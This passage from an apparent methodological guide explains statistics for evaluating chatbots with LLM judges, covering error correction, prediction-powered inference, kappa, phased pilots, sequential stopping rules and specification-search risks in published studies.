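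Experts should label answers from both prompts, because the judge's error rates may differ between them. Suppose the new prompt leaves the harm at 4% but makes the chatbot's answers clearer, so that the judge's specificity rises from 95% to 97%. The judge then reports 8% under the old prompt and 6.1% under the new one. If the company corrects both figures with the error rates it measured under the old prompt, it gets 4% and 1.4%, and wrongly announces that it has removed almost two-thirds of the harm. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) identifies this kind of error as the main risk of sharing one set of expert labels across models, and warns that corrections and their intervals can become unstable when the set is small.

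### Combining the judge's scores with expert labels

Prediction-powered inference uses expert labels to measure the judge's average error directly, without estimating sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for any study that has a few reliable measurements and many machine predictions. In its simplest form, the estimate is

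judge's average over all answers + average of (expert's label − judge's label) over the labelled answers

If the judge flags 8% of 10,000 answers, and on a random 500 of them it flags 40 where the experts find 20 harmful, the second term is −4 points and the estimate is 4%. The method requires no assumptions about how the judge works, but the experts have to label a representative sample. Lee and colleagues show that the estimate is biased when the true rate among the labelled answers differs from the rate in the study. For example, suppose the company reused expert labels from a pilot with 20% harm, where the judge's errors cancelled out. The second term would then be zero and the estimate would stay at 8%. The correction for sensitivity and specificity would still give 4%, provided that both were the same in the pilot as in the study.

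Even with a representative sample, the simple version can be less precise than using the expert labels alone. Each labelled answer contributes −1 if the judge raised a false alarm, +1 if it missed harm, and 0 otherwise. When 4% of answers are harmful, the company's judge disagrees with the experts on 5.6% of answers, more than the share that are harmful. This makes the variance per label about 0.054, compared with 0.038 without the judge. The company would therefore need 42% more labels for the same precision. When 50% of answers are harmful, the same judge cuts the variance from 0.25 to 0.12 and halves the number of labels needed.

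*PPI++* (2023) fixes this by multiplying the judge's labels in both terms by a weight. A weight of 1 gives the simple version, and a weight of 0 removes the judge's labels from the estimate. The method chooses the weight from the data, and with enough data it should do no worse than the expert labels alone. For the company's judge, the best weight at a 4% rate is about 0.39, which saves 29% of the expert labels.

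The table gives the number of expert labels needed for a 95% interval of the stated width, if the judge has scored a practically unlimited number of answers and the experts label a random sample:

| Method | True rate 4%, to within 2 points | True rate 50%, to within 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels alone | 369 | 385 |
| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | 888 | 284 |
| Prediction-powered inference, simple | 523 | 184 |
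| Prediction-powered inference, tuned weight | 261 | 164 |

To compare the two prompts at 4% and 2%, the company would need about 850 expert labels per prompt with the tuned weight, down from 1,139. It could instead use only the judge to score 4,700 answers per prompt at little cost, but would have to assume the judge makes the same errors under both prompts.

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns this approach into a plan for how many human reviews a study needs. The judge scores all N answers and people review a random n of them. If a study without a judge would need n* human reviews, then Kim's formula, rearranged, is

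n = (1 − R²) / (1/n* − R²/N)

R² is the squared correlation between the human ratings and the ratings that the judge's scores predict. It runs from 0 for a useless judge to 1 for a perfect one. In Kim's example, a study needs the equivalent of 200 human reviews and R² is 0.7. If the judge scores 2,000 answers, 65 human reviews are enough. Scoring more answers cannot bring the number below n* × (1 − R²), which is 60 here. With an R² of 0.1, the judge is hardly worth running. A study that needs 100 reviews without a judge would still need 95 if the judge scored 200 answers, and 92 if it scored 400.

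The plan depends on an R² from a pilot, and R² changes with the rate of harm even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. For the company's judge, R² is 0.58 when half the answers are harmful and 0.29 when 4% are. A team that chose harmful answers for half of its pilot, to test the judge better, would plan for 157 expert labels instead of the 261 in the table.

People can also review more of the kinds of answers that the judge scores less accurately. Kim considers 1,000 answers, where R² is 0.8 for half and 0.3 for the other half. To match the precision of 200 human reviews, the best plan reviews 33 answers from the first half and 61 from the second, for a total of 94. Reviewing 150 from the first and 45 from the second would reach the same precision but take 195 reviews. However, the best plan rarely saves much compared with reviewing the same share of each kind. The largest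 saving in Kim's comparisons was 12.9%.

### What agreement between raters can show

Many teams have experts label some convenient answers, check how often the judge agrees, and, if agreement is high enough, set the expert labels aside and let the judge score everything. Kim objects that this throws away the most reliable data in the study.

The percentage of agreement is a poor guide when harm is rare. A judge that passed every answer would agree with the experts 96% of the time at a 4% harm rate, while the company's judge, which catches four-fifths of the harm, agrees 94.4% of the time. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

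kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would agree if each kept their overall rate of flagging but flagged answers at random. Kappa is 1 when the raters always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance, so the judge that passes everything gets 0.

But kappa also falls when nearly all the scores are alike, even if the judge is no worse. For the judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, it changes as follows:

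| True rate of harm | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 50.0% | 0.75 |
| 20% | 92.0% | 68.0% | 0.75 |
| 4% | 94.4% | 88.6% | 0.51 |
| 1% | 94.9% | 93.4% | 0.22 |

Agreement rises down the table while kappa falls sharply, a pattern statisticians call the kappa paradox. When harm is rare, chance agreement is so high that a few false alarms account for most of the gap between it and perfect agreement. A team that requires a kappa of at least 0.6 would accept this judge on a test set with many harmful answers and reject it on ordinary traffic. Teams can avoid this problem by reporting sensitivity and specificity separately, along with the numbers of harmful and harmless answers used to calculate them.

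In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash mark research reports from three AI systems against 931 yes-or-no criteria. The two judges agreed on 78.5% of the marks, with a kappa of 0.53. The company's judge in the table has about the same kappa at a 4% rate, but its agreement is 16 points higher. Both of the study's judges ranked Gemini's research system above OpenAI's, but the gap was significant only with Claude as the judge (p = 0.003, compared with p = 0.219 for Gemini 3 Flash).

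For scores on a scale, researchers often use weighted kappa, which counts near misses as partial agreement. The quadratic version penalises a disagreement by the square of its size, so an error of four steps counts sixteen times as much as an error of one step. In a second test, Rao and Callison-Burch compared Gemini 3 Flash with reference labels on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations. On the four criteria with ordered scales, the judge matched the reference score exactly 38% to 58% of the time and was within one step 85% to 93% of the time. Weighted kappa for one of these criteria, naturalness, was 0.72. Yet the judge's overall scores were on average 0.17 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. This wouldn't matter much for ranking conversations, but it would for checking them against a fixed pass mark. On response length, which has no ordered scale, the judge matched the reference label 81% of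 the time but recognised only 14% of the answers that were too long.

An average kappa can also hide large differences between criteria. Kim cites a study by Kumar and colleagues in which the weighted kappa between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathic communication.

None of these statistics can show that the rubric measures what the team intends. The earlier rubric counts every answer without a referral to a doctor as harmful. Referrals are easy to spot, so an expert and a judge who both follow this rubric would have a kappa close to 1, but an answer that gives a dangerous dose and then says "ask your doctor" would still pass. A vaguer rubric about harm itself might have a lower kappa and be the better measure. To find out whether a rubric measures harm, the team needs evidence from outside it, such as clinicians' own judgement of which answers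 could hurt a patient.

### When the wording of the policy changes the verdict

A judge's measured error rates apply only to the rubric wording used in the test. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested how judges respond when the wording changes but the meaning stays the same. The judges read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy, then labelled the agent's behaviour safe or unsafe. The researchers rewrote the policy by changing the sentence structure, swapping words for synonyms, or moving the exceptions to the front. Three annotators had to agree that a rewrite preserved the policy's force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default rule and risk threshold.

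Judges sometimes change their verdict even when nothing has changed, so Weng and colleagues also ran the original policy three times at temperature zero. They subtracted the rate at which those verdicts disagreed from the rate at which verdicts flipped after a rewrite. Without this step, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked like the least stable judge. Most of its flips also occurred on a simple rerun:

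| Judge | Disagreement between identical reruns | Extra flips after a rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% (not significant) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | none |

Weng and colleagues pre-registered 5% as the smallest effect that would matter in practice. Three of the four small judges showed a statistically significant effect, but only Gemini 3 Flash exceeded 5% when the three kinds of rewrite were pooled. Some individual rewrites had larger effects. Moving the exceptions to the front flipped an extra 9.1% of DeepSeek's verdicts, and changing the sentence structure flipped an extra 10.4% of Gemini's, although the paper's abstract gives 9.1% as the maximum. Gemini also returned many unreadable verdicts after rewrites. Counting these as flips raises its figure from 7.6% to 26.6%, so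 the result here also depends on the rule for invalid outputs.

The judges in the paper followed the content of the policy, and its wording added a smaller error. When the researchers replaced a strict policy with a lenient one, 32% to 71% of verdicts flipped, and all but one of the flips in the whole experiment went from unsafe to safe. These results don't support the paper's claim that judges respond to meaningless rewrites about as strongly as to real changes in the policy and cannot tell the two apart. The error from wording can still be larger than the effect a study is looking for. It also varies from policy to policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the steadiest of the four small judges under the main policy and the least steady under a second one.

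Weng and colleagues give a formula for the number of cases such a test needs:

n = (1.96 × σ₀ + 0.84 × σ₁)² / δ²

Here δ is the extra flip rate to detect, p₀ is the rate of disagreement between identical reruns, σ₀² is p₀(1 − p₀), and σ₁² is (p₀ + δ)(1 − p₀ − δ). With p₀ at 5%, detecting an extra flip rate of 5% takes 185 cases, and detecting 3% takes 477. The paper describes a p₀ of 5% as typical of Claude and Gemini, but in its results their rates are 0.7% and 1.1%. With p₀ at 1%, detecting an extra flip rate of 5% would take only 63 cases. The formula treats p₀ as known, but a study has to estimate it from reruns, so these numbers are a starting point for a simulation.

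### Simple rubrics and tests of the judge

RAND, a non-profit research organisation, tested whether more elaborate grading methods work better than a single prompt. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of having a model grade open-ended answers. The simplest gives the model the experts' rubric and asks for a score in one step. The other four have a model rewrite the rubric, check a list of items one by one, break the rubric into weighted sub-criteria, or tune the prompt automatically on synthetic examples. Five models graded school essays, biology answers, attempts by AI agents to order DNA, and responses to harmful requests, all of which experts had already scored.

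The single rubric was usually at least as accurate as the alternatives. When GPT-4.1 graded responses to harmful requests, the single rubric's average error was 10% of the scale, compared with 24% for the sub-criteria, 44% for the rewritten rubric and 47% for the tuned prompt. The main exception was the biology test, where checking items one by one cut the error of the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku from 26% to 16%.

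The report's headline result, a reduction in error of 9 to 25 percentage points, compares the single rubric on newer or larger models with the same kind of rubric on weaker ones, so it doesn't measure the benefit of simplicity. The comparison between methods has a weakness too, because four of the five models had an error of almost exactly 44% on the harmful requests with the rewritten rubric. This suggests that one bad rubric pushed them all towards the same score, which is a good reason to check a rewritten rubric against expert scores but weak evidence that rewriting never helps.

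Dev and colleagues also found that GPT-4.1 with the single rubric graded essays slightly more accurately than three people without writing expertise, at less than a thousandth of the cost. The difference was not significant on the biology answers. They measured accuracy by average absolute error, which has the same weakness as raw agreement when harm is rare. For yes-or-no labels at a 4% harm rate, the company's judge has an average error of 5.6%, while a judge that passes everything has an average error of 4%.

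A second RAND project tests a given judge by altering the answers it scores. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) describe software that either rewrites an answer so that its correct score should change, or changes only its layout, wording or length, so that the score should stay the same. They tried it with four judges on each of four benchmarks, and no judge was reliable on all of them. They conclude that changes in layout make judges less reliable than paraphrases do. On the essay benchmark, the judges gave the expected score to between 35% and 53% of the essays with altered layout, and to 60% of the paraphrased ones. But they gave it to only 37.5% of repeated copies of unaltered essays, so much of the apparent effect of layout may be ordinary instability, which Weng and colleagues' subtraction would have removed.

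Most of these tests used only ten answers. The test on AI agents used 16 records edited to contain a violation and 16 edited to contain none. Claude Opus 4.5 missed five of the violations, while GPT-4o missed two, a difference that could easily be chance. Claude also raised one false alarm, so its estimated specificity is 94%, with a 95% interval from about 72% to 99%. If the specificity of the company's judge were this uncertain, correcting its reported rate of 8% could give a true rate anywhere from zero to almost 9%.

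## Testing the measurement in phases before spending expert time

If a company learns only after a study that its judge raises too many false alarms, it has already used up its experts' time. In a phased design, the company first tests the judge and the rubric on samples small enough to throw away, and starts the main study only if they pass. Each phase ends in a gate, a rule written in advance that determines whether the study continues, goes back for revision or stops.

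For the second company's chatbot, the phases might look like this:

| Phase | Failures it can catch | Gate | What may still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The judge scores answers of known quality, three times each | Parsing faults, a misread rubric, unstable verdicts | The judge flags at least 27 of 30 planted errors, passes at least 27 of 30 sound answers and repeats its verdict on at least 57 of the 60 | Everything |
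| 2. Two experts score 100 answers blind | A rubric that experts read differently, a judge that departs from them | Kappa of at least 0.6 between the experts, then between the judge and their agreed labels | Rubric and judge prompt, followed by a new test on new answers |
| 3. The team estimates the baseline rate | A rate too low or too high for the planned sample | The sample size the study now needs fits the budget | Questions, sample size, primary outcome |
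| 4. The team freezes and registers the plan | Unrecorded choices, code that doesn't run | A full run on made-up answers works and the registration has no gaps | Only what a dated amendment covers |
| 5. The confirmatory study runs on fresh questions | Too many unusable answers | No more than 10% of answers are invalid | Nothing outside the registered rules |

Answers of known quality take little expert time to produce. The company takes 30 sound answers, copies each one and plants an error in the copy, such as a dose ten times too high. Running the judge on all 60 can expose faults that have nothing to do with medicine, such as a parser that reads "not harmful" as "harmful". Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, because planted errors are usually easier to spot than the ones a chatbot makes.

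DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, built a six-stage pipeline for a chatbot that coaches dental hygiene students. Each stage has a decision rule, and only the last one needs experts. Five judges scored two small models on seven measures. The early checks showed that some of one model's answers broke off before the end, and that one judge reported hallucinations that no other judge saw. Neither problem was visible in the raw scores. The expert stage has not yet been carried out. The earlier checks can rule out a bad judge, but they can't show that the remaining ones are accurate because, as DeShong and colleagues point out, judges can agree with one another and all be wrong.

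In the expert phase, the two experts work separately, without seeing each other's scores, the judge's scores or the prompt behind each answer. If they often disagree, the rubric is probably ambiguous, and replacing the judge won't help. The company should pick the 100 answers so that many are harmful, since a random sample at a 4% rate would contain only about four harmful ones. If it revises the rubric, it has to test the new version on new answers, because a rubric rewritten to settle particular disagreements will do well on the answers that caused them.

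To estimate the baseline rate, the company runs only the old prompt on a random sample of ordinary users' questions. It might find that the rate is 4% rather than the expected 20%, without learning how the new prompt compares.

Freezing the plan means saving the final prompts, rubric, judge version, parser and analysis code. At this point, the company could also state whether it changed its criteria after tuning the judge and what rule it used to decide when to stop tuning. Both questions are in *LLJ Cards* (2026), a reporting checklist for language models used as judges. The confirmatory study then uses questions that were not used in any earlier phase.

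The company should also register the gates before it reaches them, which Vaccaro's staged registration allows. In her example, if the model's accuracy in the pilot is below 20%, the researchers lengthen the context by 500 tokens (the word fragments a model reads). If it is above 90%, they switch to harder items from a backup set. Differences between conditions are hard to detect when accuracy is near either extreme.

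Such rules are less reliable when the pilot is small. With 20 pilot questions, a model whose true accuracy is 85% would score above 90% about 18% of the time, and the researchers would switch to harder items unnecessarily. A written gate also works only if researchers follow it, and IatroBench, a pre-registered study of model answers, skipped one of its own.

### When a pilot pays for itself

If an expert needs six minutes per answer, having two experts score every answer takes 20 expert-hours for a pilot of 100 answers and 300 for a main study of 1,500. Suppose the rubric has a probability p of failing so badly that the company has to repeat the main study. Without a pilot, the expected scoring time is 300 + 300p hours. If a pilot catches every failure and a single revision always fixes the rubric, it is 320 hours. The two are equal when p is 20/300, so the pilot saves time on average if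 the chance of failure is above about 7%.

Some of these assumptions favor the pilot, and others count against it. The next table changes them one at a time, except in the fourth row, which changes two. From the second row on, it also includes 20 hours for a new pilot after every revision.

| Assumptions | Piloting saves expert time if the chance of failure is above |
|---|---|
| The pilot catches every failure and one revision repairs it | 6.7% |
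| The company also pilots the revised rubric | 7.1% |
| The pilot catches only half of the failures | 14.3% |
| The pilot catches 70% of failures and wrongly stops 30% of sound rubrics | 12.9% |
| Half of the expert hours in a failed study remain usable | 15.4% |
| Each revision has only a 50% chance of working | 3.6% |

The last row is lower because, without a pilot, the company would need another full study to discover that a revision had failed. The fifth row matters when only the judge's prompt was wrong, because the experts' labels stay valid and the company can run the judge again.

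The company knows less about the chance of failure than about the other numbers. A rubric that no expert has tried probably fails more than one time in seven, while one that has already worked with the same judge and similar questions may not need a 20-hour test. The calculation also assumes that the company would notice a failed study and repeat it. If it didn't notice, it would spend no additional hours but would act on a wrong result.

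### How often a gate gives the wrong answer

A gate rests on a small sample, so chance affects who gets through. The standard error of kappa is approximately

√[observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / n] / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose half of the 100 answers are harmful and the true kappa is 0.6, which means 80% agreement when chance would give 50%. The standard error of kappa is 0.04 / 0.5, or 0.08, so the 95% interval is about 0.16 either way. A judge whose true kappa is exactly at the 0.6 threshold will pass about half the time.

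The gate is more reliable for judges whose true kappa is further from the threshold. A judge with a true kappa of 0.7 passes about 92% of the time, and one with 0.5 passes about 12%. Halving the interval to ±0.08 takes 400 answers. If the company instead used a random sample of 100 answers with a 4% harm rate, and the judge also flagged 4% of answers, chance agreement would be about 92%. The interval around a kappa of 0.6 would then be about ±0.44, making the gate close to useless.

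Retesting makes a gate easier to pass by chance. If the true kappa is 0.5 and the company tests five wordings of the rubric, none better than the others, on 100 new answers each, the chance that at least one passes is about 48%. This is a specification search, even though each test is sound. The plan should therefore limit the number of attempts, and the registration should list the failed ones.

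Some gates also become easier to pass as the sample shrinks. For each measure, DeShong and colleagues compared how well a locally run judge agreed with two commercial judges and how well the commercial judges agreed with each other. They kept the local judge for that measure if the confidence interval for the difference included zero. They note that this is not evidence of equivalence. With fewer answers, the intervals would be wider and worse judges would pass. A non-inferiority test with a stated margin avoids this problem.

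### Why the pilot should not supply the effect size

A pilot can show whether the instrument works and roughly how common the behaviour is, but it gives a poor estimate of how much the new prompt helps. Suppose the true rates under the two prompts are 20% and 10%, and the company tries each prompt on 40 questions. The observed difference has a standard error of 7.9 percentage points. About one in eight such pilots would show a difference of 20 points or more, at least twice the true difference.

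If the pilot gave 25% and 5%, the sample-size formula would give only 47 answers per prompt. A study of that size has about 28% power to detect the true difference. If the pilot gave 15% and 12.5%, the formula would give 2,975, and the company might give up on a prompt that works. Running too small a study is the more likely mistake in practice, because teams tend to continue when a pilot looks promising. The company should instead plan for the smallest improvement that would change its decision, and take only the baseline rate and the variances from the pilot.

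The pilot's answers should stay out of the main test as well. The company may have rewritten the rubric or the prompt to suit them, so they no longer measure how either performs on new questions. Adding to a pilot until the result is significant also produces false positives. *A Tutorial on Hunting Statistical Significance by Chasing N* demonstrates this with a million simulated data sets in which there was no effect. Each began with six participants and grew one at a time to 30, with a test after every addition. The first test gave the expected 5% of false positives, and the total grew with each new test. According to the tutorial, researchers often see adding participants in this way as a legitimate means of increasing power.

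### Adjusting the sample size without seeing the result

In an internal pilot, medical researchers use the first part of the main study to check the assumptions behind the sample size. They leave the treatments and measurements unchanged, and the early data may stay in the final analysis. *Sample size recalculation based on the overall success rate* applies this approach, which goes back to Wittes and Brittain (1990), to trials with a yes-or-no outcome. The recalculation is blinded because it uses the success rate of all participants together, so nobody needs to know which group did better.

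The company planned for rates of 20% and 10%, which average 15%. Suppose a colleague counts the harmful answers among the first 200, half from each prompt, without separating them by prompt, and finds six, a pooled rate of 3%. If the new prompt still halves the rate of harmful answers, the two rates are 4% and 2%, and the company needs 1,139 answers per prompt instead of 197. It can then collect more answers or stop because it can't afford them, and either way nobody has seen whether the new prompt is doing better. The new sample size is a rough estimate. The 95% interval for 6 out of 200 runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%, which corresponds to anything from about 510 to 2,500 answers per prompt, so the registration should state a maximum sample size.

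This kind of recalculation has little effect on false positives when the team does it as planned. *An internal pilot design for prospective cancer screening trials* deals with a similar problem, in which the frequency of a disease is unknown before the trial. In its simulations, the false-positive rate in small samples rose to at most 5.6%, and the paper offers a correction.

Blinding can fail, though. *Maximum type I error rate inflation from sample size reassessment* shows that a second outcome can reveal which group is which, and that this can increase false positives. In the company's study, if the new prompt makes answers noticeably shorter, anyone who reads them might guess which prompt produced them. The colleague should therefore receive only the total count, at a time fixed beforehand.

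The risk is greater if the company looks at the difference between the prompts before it chooses a new sample size. According to FDA's draft guideline *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), choosing the sample size this way can more than double the false-positive rate if the analysis ignores the adjustment. The guideline covers only changes that researchers planned before the trial, when they must also have set the rule for making them.

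### Stopping early

Simon's two-stage design comes from early cancer trials, in which researchers want to drop an ineffective drug after treating only a few patients. The company could use it to check a set of questions written to provoke harmful advice. Suppose the set is useful if 30% of the answers are harmful and useless if 10% or fewer are. Experts first read 10 answers. If at most one is harmful, the company stops and rewrites the questions. Otherwise the experts read 19 more, and the company keeps the set if at least 6 of the 29 answers are harmful.

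This rule keeps a useless set less than 5% of the time and a useful one about 80% of the time. A single-stage design with the same error limits would need 25 answers. The two-stage design needs 29 answers if it runs to the end, but only 15 on average when the true rate is 10%. If the true rate is 4%, it stops after the first ten answers 94% of the time.

Stopping early because a treatment seems to work requires more care. Suppose the company tests for significance after each 20% of its planned answers and stops as soon as the p-value drops below 0.05. If the prompts are equally good, each look adds another chance of a false positive. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the overall false-positive rate as 8% for two looks, 14% for five, 19% for ten and 37% for a hundred. The rate for five looks is lower than the 23% for five separate studies because each look includes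 the data from earlier ones, so the results tend to agree. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies the reporting guideline for randomised trials, gives a rate of about 19% for five interim looks, which is the first paper's figure for ten.

*Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) illustrates the problem with a simulated trial in which both treatments succeed 30% of the time. At 143 participants per group, one group had 45 successes and the other 29, a gap of 11 percentage points (p = 0.042). At the end of the trial, the groups still differed by 16 successes, but they were larger, so the gap was only 4.5 points (p = 0.212).

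Group-sequential designs correct for this by setting a stricter threshold at some or all of the looks. With five evenly spaced looks, Pocock's rule requires a p-value below about 0.016 at each one. The O'Brien-Fleming rule requires very strong evidence at the early looks but has a final threshold of about 0.04, so a study that runs to the end loses little statistical power. Alpha-spending functions extend these rules to irregularly spaced looks by dividing the 5% false-positive risk among them according to how much of the data has been collected.

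A team can also stop for futility, when the study has little chance of reaching significance. Ciolino and colleagues explain that a common rule is to stop if that chance falls below a limit between 10% and 20%. This doesn't create false positives, but it lowers power because some studies that would have succeeded stop too soon.

Early stopping for success also exaggerates the effect, since a study is most likely to stop when chance has made the difference look large. According to FDA's guideline, adaptive designs may not be worthwhile if participants join quickly relative to the time needed to measure their outcomes. This applies to many language model evaluations, because a model can produce all its answers before an expert has read the first hundred. A sequential design therefore mainly saves expert hours, and only if the experts read the answers in batches.

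### Sequential testing in a search for hidden biases

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used these rules to find features that influence a language model's decisions but rarely appear in its stated reasoning. Seven models decided whether to interview job candidates, approve loans or admit students. For each task, another language model read 30 of the applications and suggested features that might matter, such as religion. The researchers then generated two versions of each application, one with the feature and one without, and compared the decisions with McNemar's test.

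The study began with 20 applications from each of ten clusters and doubled the number at each stage. It stopped testing a feature early if the evidence crossed an O'Brien-Fleming threshold, if the feature's chance of reaching significance fell below 1%, or if the model cited the feature as a reason in more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. These rules cut the number of tests by about 40% and the total cost from about $7,500 to about $5,000. The search found 52 biases, including one in which Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions.

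Arcuschin and colleagues describe the 30 applications as clearly separate from the statistical tests, but at least one loan test used all 2,500 applications, so it must have included those 30. The overlap probably did little harm, since it is about 1% of the data and the model that suggested the features never saw the decisions. They also say their estimates are lower bounds because the strict thresholds screen out borderline results. This is true of the number of biases, but strict thresholds tend to make the estimated size of each detected bias too large. A replication on new applications would give better estimates.

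The researchers' check of their judge shows that 100 items give only a rough estimate of agreement. Two of the researchers labelled 100 samples for whether the model had cited the feature as a reason, with a kappa of 0.74 between them. The judge used in the study had a kappa of 0.67 with their consensus. The 95% interval for the judge's kappa is roughly 0.52 to 0.82, so the true value could easily be below 0.6, the threshold they use for substantial agreement.

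### A rubric that failed on answers of known quality

In *JudgmentBench* (2026), researchers from Stanford University and the companies Snorkel AI and Harvey tested whether lawyers can recognise good legal work with a rubric. They took 30 tasks from Harvey's collection, each with an expert-written rubric, and prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to produce work that was excellent, good or intermediate on six dimensions, including precision and completeness. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers with the rubric or compared them in pairs, picking the better of each.

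Comparison recovered the intended quality order far better than rubric scoring did. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparison and 0.150 for the rubrics, a difference of 0.758 (95% interval 0.494 to 1.021). With three levels and no ties, this correlation is 1 for the correct order, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and negative for anything worse. Random orders would average zero, so the rubric scores contained little information about the intended quality. Comparison was also faster, with a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison and 4.74 minutes per rubric score.

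The supposedly known quality of the answers was uncertain. A lawyer with over 30 years of experience judged the differences realistic, but when GPT-5.4 compared answers from neighbouring levels, it picked the supposedly better one only 67% to 69% of the time. The prompt also raised or lowered all six dimensions together. The researchers acknowledge that rubrics might do better on answers with mixed strengths, and that lawyers may have picked up on differences in style when they compared answers. The result is strong evidence against using these rubrics to rank these answers, but weaker evidence against rubrics in general.

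Comparison wouldn't solve the chatbot company's problem either. The company needs to know how often harm occurs, and the better of two answers may still be harmful. Whether comparison saves time also depends on the number of answers. Three answers make three pairs, but ten make 45, which would take about 86 minutes to compare at the median pace. Scoring ten answers with a rubric would take 47 minutes.

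The lawyers' 242 hours on the study were worth about $242,000 at the researchers' assumed rate of $1,000 an hour. At their average pace, 20 hours would have covered about 84 sets of three scores or comparisons. A pilot of that size would probably have been enough to raise serious doubts for a team planning to rank models with such a rubric.

### What the phases cost

Testing in phases takes time, and the delay can do harm. If the chatbot has 1,000 conversations a day and the new prompt would lower the rate of harmful answers from 4% to 2%, a four-week delay would result in about 560 additional harmful answers. The company might adopt the new prompt provisionally for some of its users while the study runs.

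The models may also change between phases. A provider can retire a version that has already passed a gate, and DeShong and colleagues warn that a chosen judge can be out of date within months. If the company loses its judge, it can test a replacement on answers the experts have already labelled. If it loses the model behind the chatbot, it needs a new baseline estimate and new expert labels, because the judge may make different errors on the new model's answers. Vaccaro recommends keeping complete logs of inputs and outputs, which show how each version behaved. A company that can store the models' weights itself avoids most of these problems.

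Small pilots also miss rare faults. If the rubric gives the wrong verdict on 1% of answers, such as those about doses for infants, a random pilot of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing none of them. A 95% chance of including at least one would require 299 answers, or about 60 hours for two experts. In a main study of 1,500 answers, the fault would affect about 15, which is a lot when only about 45 are harmful. The company can add unusual cases to the pilot, as long as it excludes them when estimating the baseline rate.

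## Experiments on tuning an evaluation until a result appears

Until a team freezes its plan, it can change the model, the prompt and the scoring rules as often as it likes. Researchers have tested how much these choices matter by running the same study in many versions and counting how often the conclusion changed.

Vaccaro did this in a test of whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of people to shift an estimate towards a number they have just seen. She crossed nine models from three families (Gemini, OpenAI and Llama) with three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. This gives 2,430 specifications, each of which a researcher could defend.

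For each specification, Vaccaro calculated an anchoring index, which is zero if the anchor has no effect and positive if the estimate moves towards it. People typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' scores ran from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. Depending on the specification, a researcher could report strong anchoring, no anchoring or reverse anchoring.

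Some of this spread may be real, because a model could anchor on one question and not on another. But chance alone would also put the extremes of 2,430 results far apart. Vaccaro offers the simulation as an illustration and doesn't claim to settle whether models anchor.

Agreement between several models is less reassuring when the researcher can choose which models to report after seeing the results. Suppose each of the nine models independently has a one-in-three chance of showing anchoring. If the researcher named three models in advance, the chance that all three would show it is about 4%. If she tried all nine and reported one from each of the three families, she would have a 35% chance of finding three that show it, or 72% if she could also try three system prompts. She could then truthfully write that three models from different families show consistent anchoring. Vaccaro calls this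 an illusion of robustness and recommends registering the full set of models and prompts, along with a rule for combining the results, and reporting every result.

### Wrong conclusions from text annotation

Vaccaro's simulation has no correct answer to check each specification against. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, used human labels as the correct answers. They collected 37 annotation tasks from published social science, such as marking sentences in British party manifestos as economically left-wing or right-wing. They had 18 models label the texts, with five to seven prompts per task.

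They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing sentences than Labour ones. They ran each test once with the human labels and once with the labels from each configuration (a combination of model and prompt). A configuration's conclusion counted as wrong if its test and the human-label test disagreed about whether there was a significant difference, or about its direction.

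When a researcher picks one configuration without looking at the results, the average risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 31% with GPT-4o to 50% with the smallest models. When the human labels showed no significant effect, GPT-4o's labels showed one for 26.3% of hypotheses. When the human labels did show an effect, GPT-4o's labels missed it 31.7% of the time and reversed it 4.3% of the time. The risk is half the sum of these three rates, so it weights hypotheses with and without an effect equally. The paper's abstract describes it as the share of all hypotheses that came out wrong, which is not quite accurate. Random labels have a risk of 52.6%, so the smallest models did little better than guessing.

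A researcher who does look at the results can choose the configuration that gives the answer she wants. The table shows how often at least one suitable configuration existed:

| Configurations the researcher can choose from | Can produce a false effect | Can hide a true effect | Can reverse a true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any model, any prompt | 94.4% | 98.1% | 68.1% |
| Any of the seven best models, any prompt | 69.7% | 68.1% | 19.9% |
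| One of the seven best models, same result with at least two prompts | 59.0% | 61.4% | 13.3% |
| One prompt, same result with at least two of the seven best models | 61.1% | 62.1% | 14.5% |

Baumann and colleagues write that a handful of reworded prompts is enough to make virtually anything significant. But the 94.4% figure also depends on being free to choose among 18 models, some of which produce labels that are close to random. The last row is more worrying, because a reader would probably trust a result that two good models reach with the same prompt. Even under that condition, researchers could find a false effect for 61% of the hypotheses that had no true effect.

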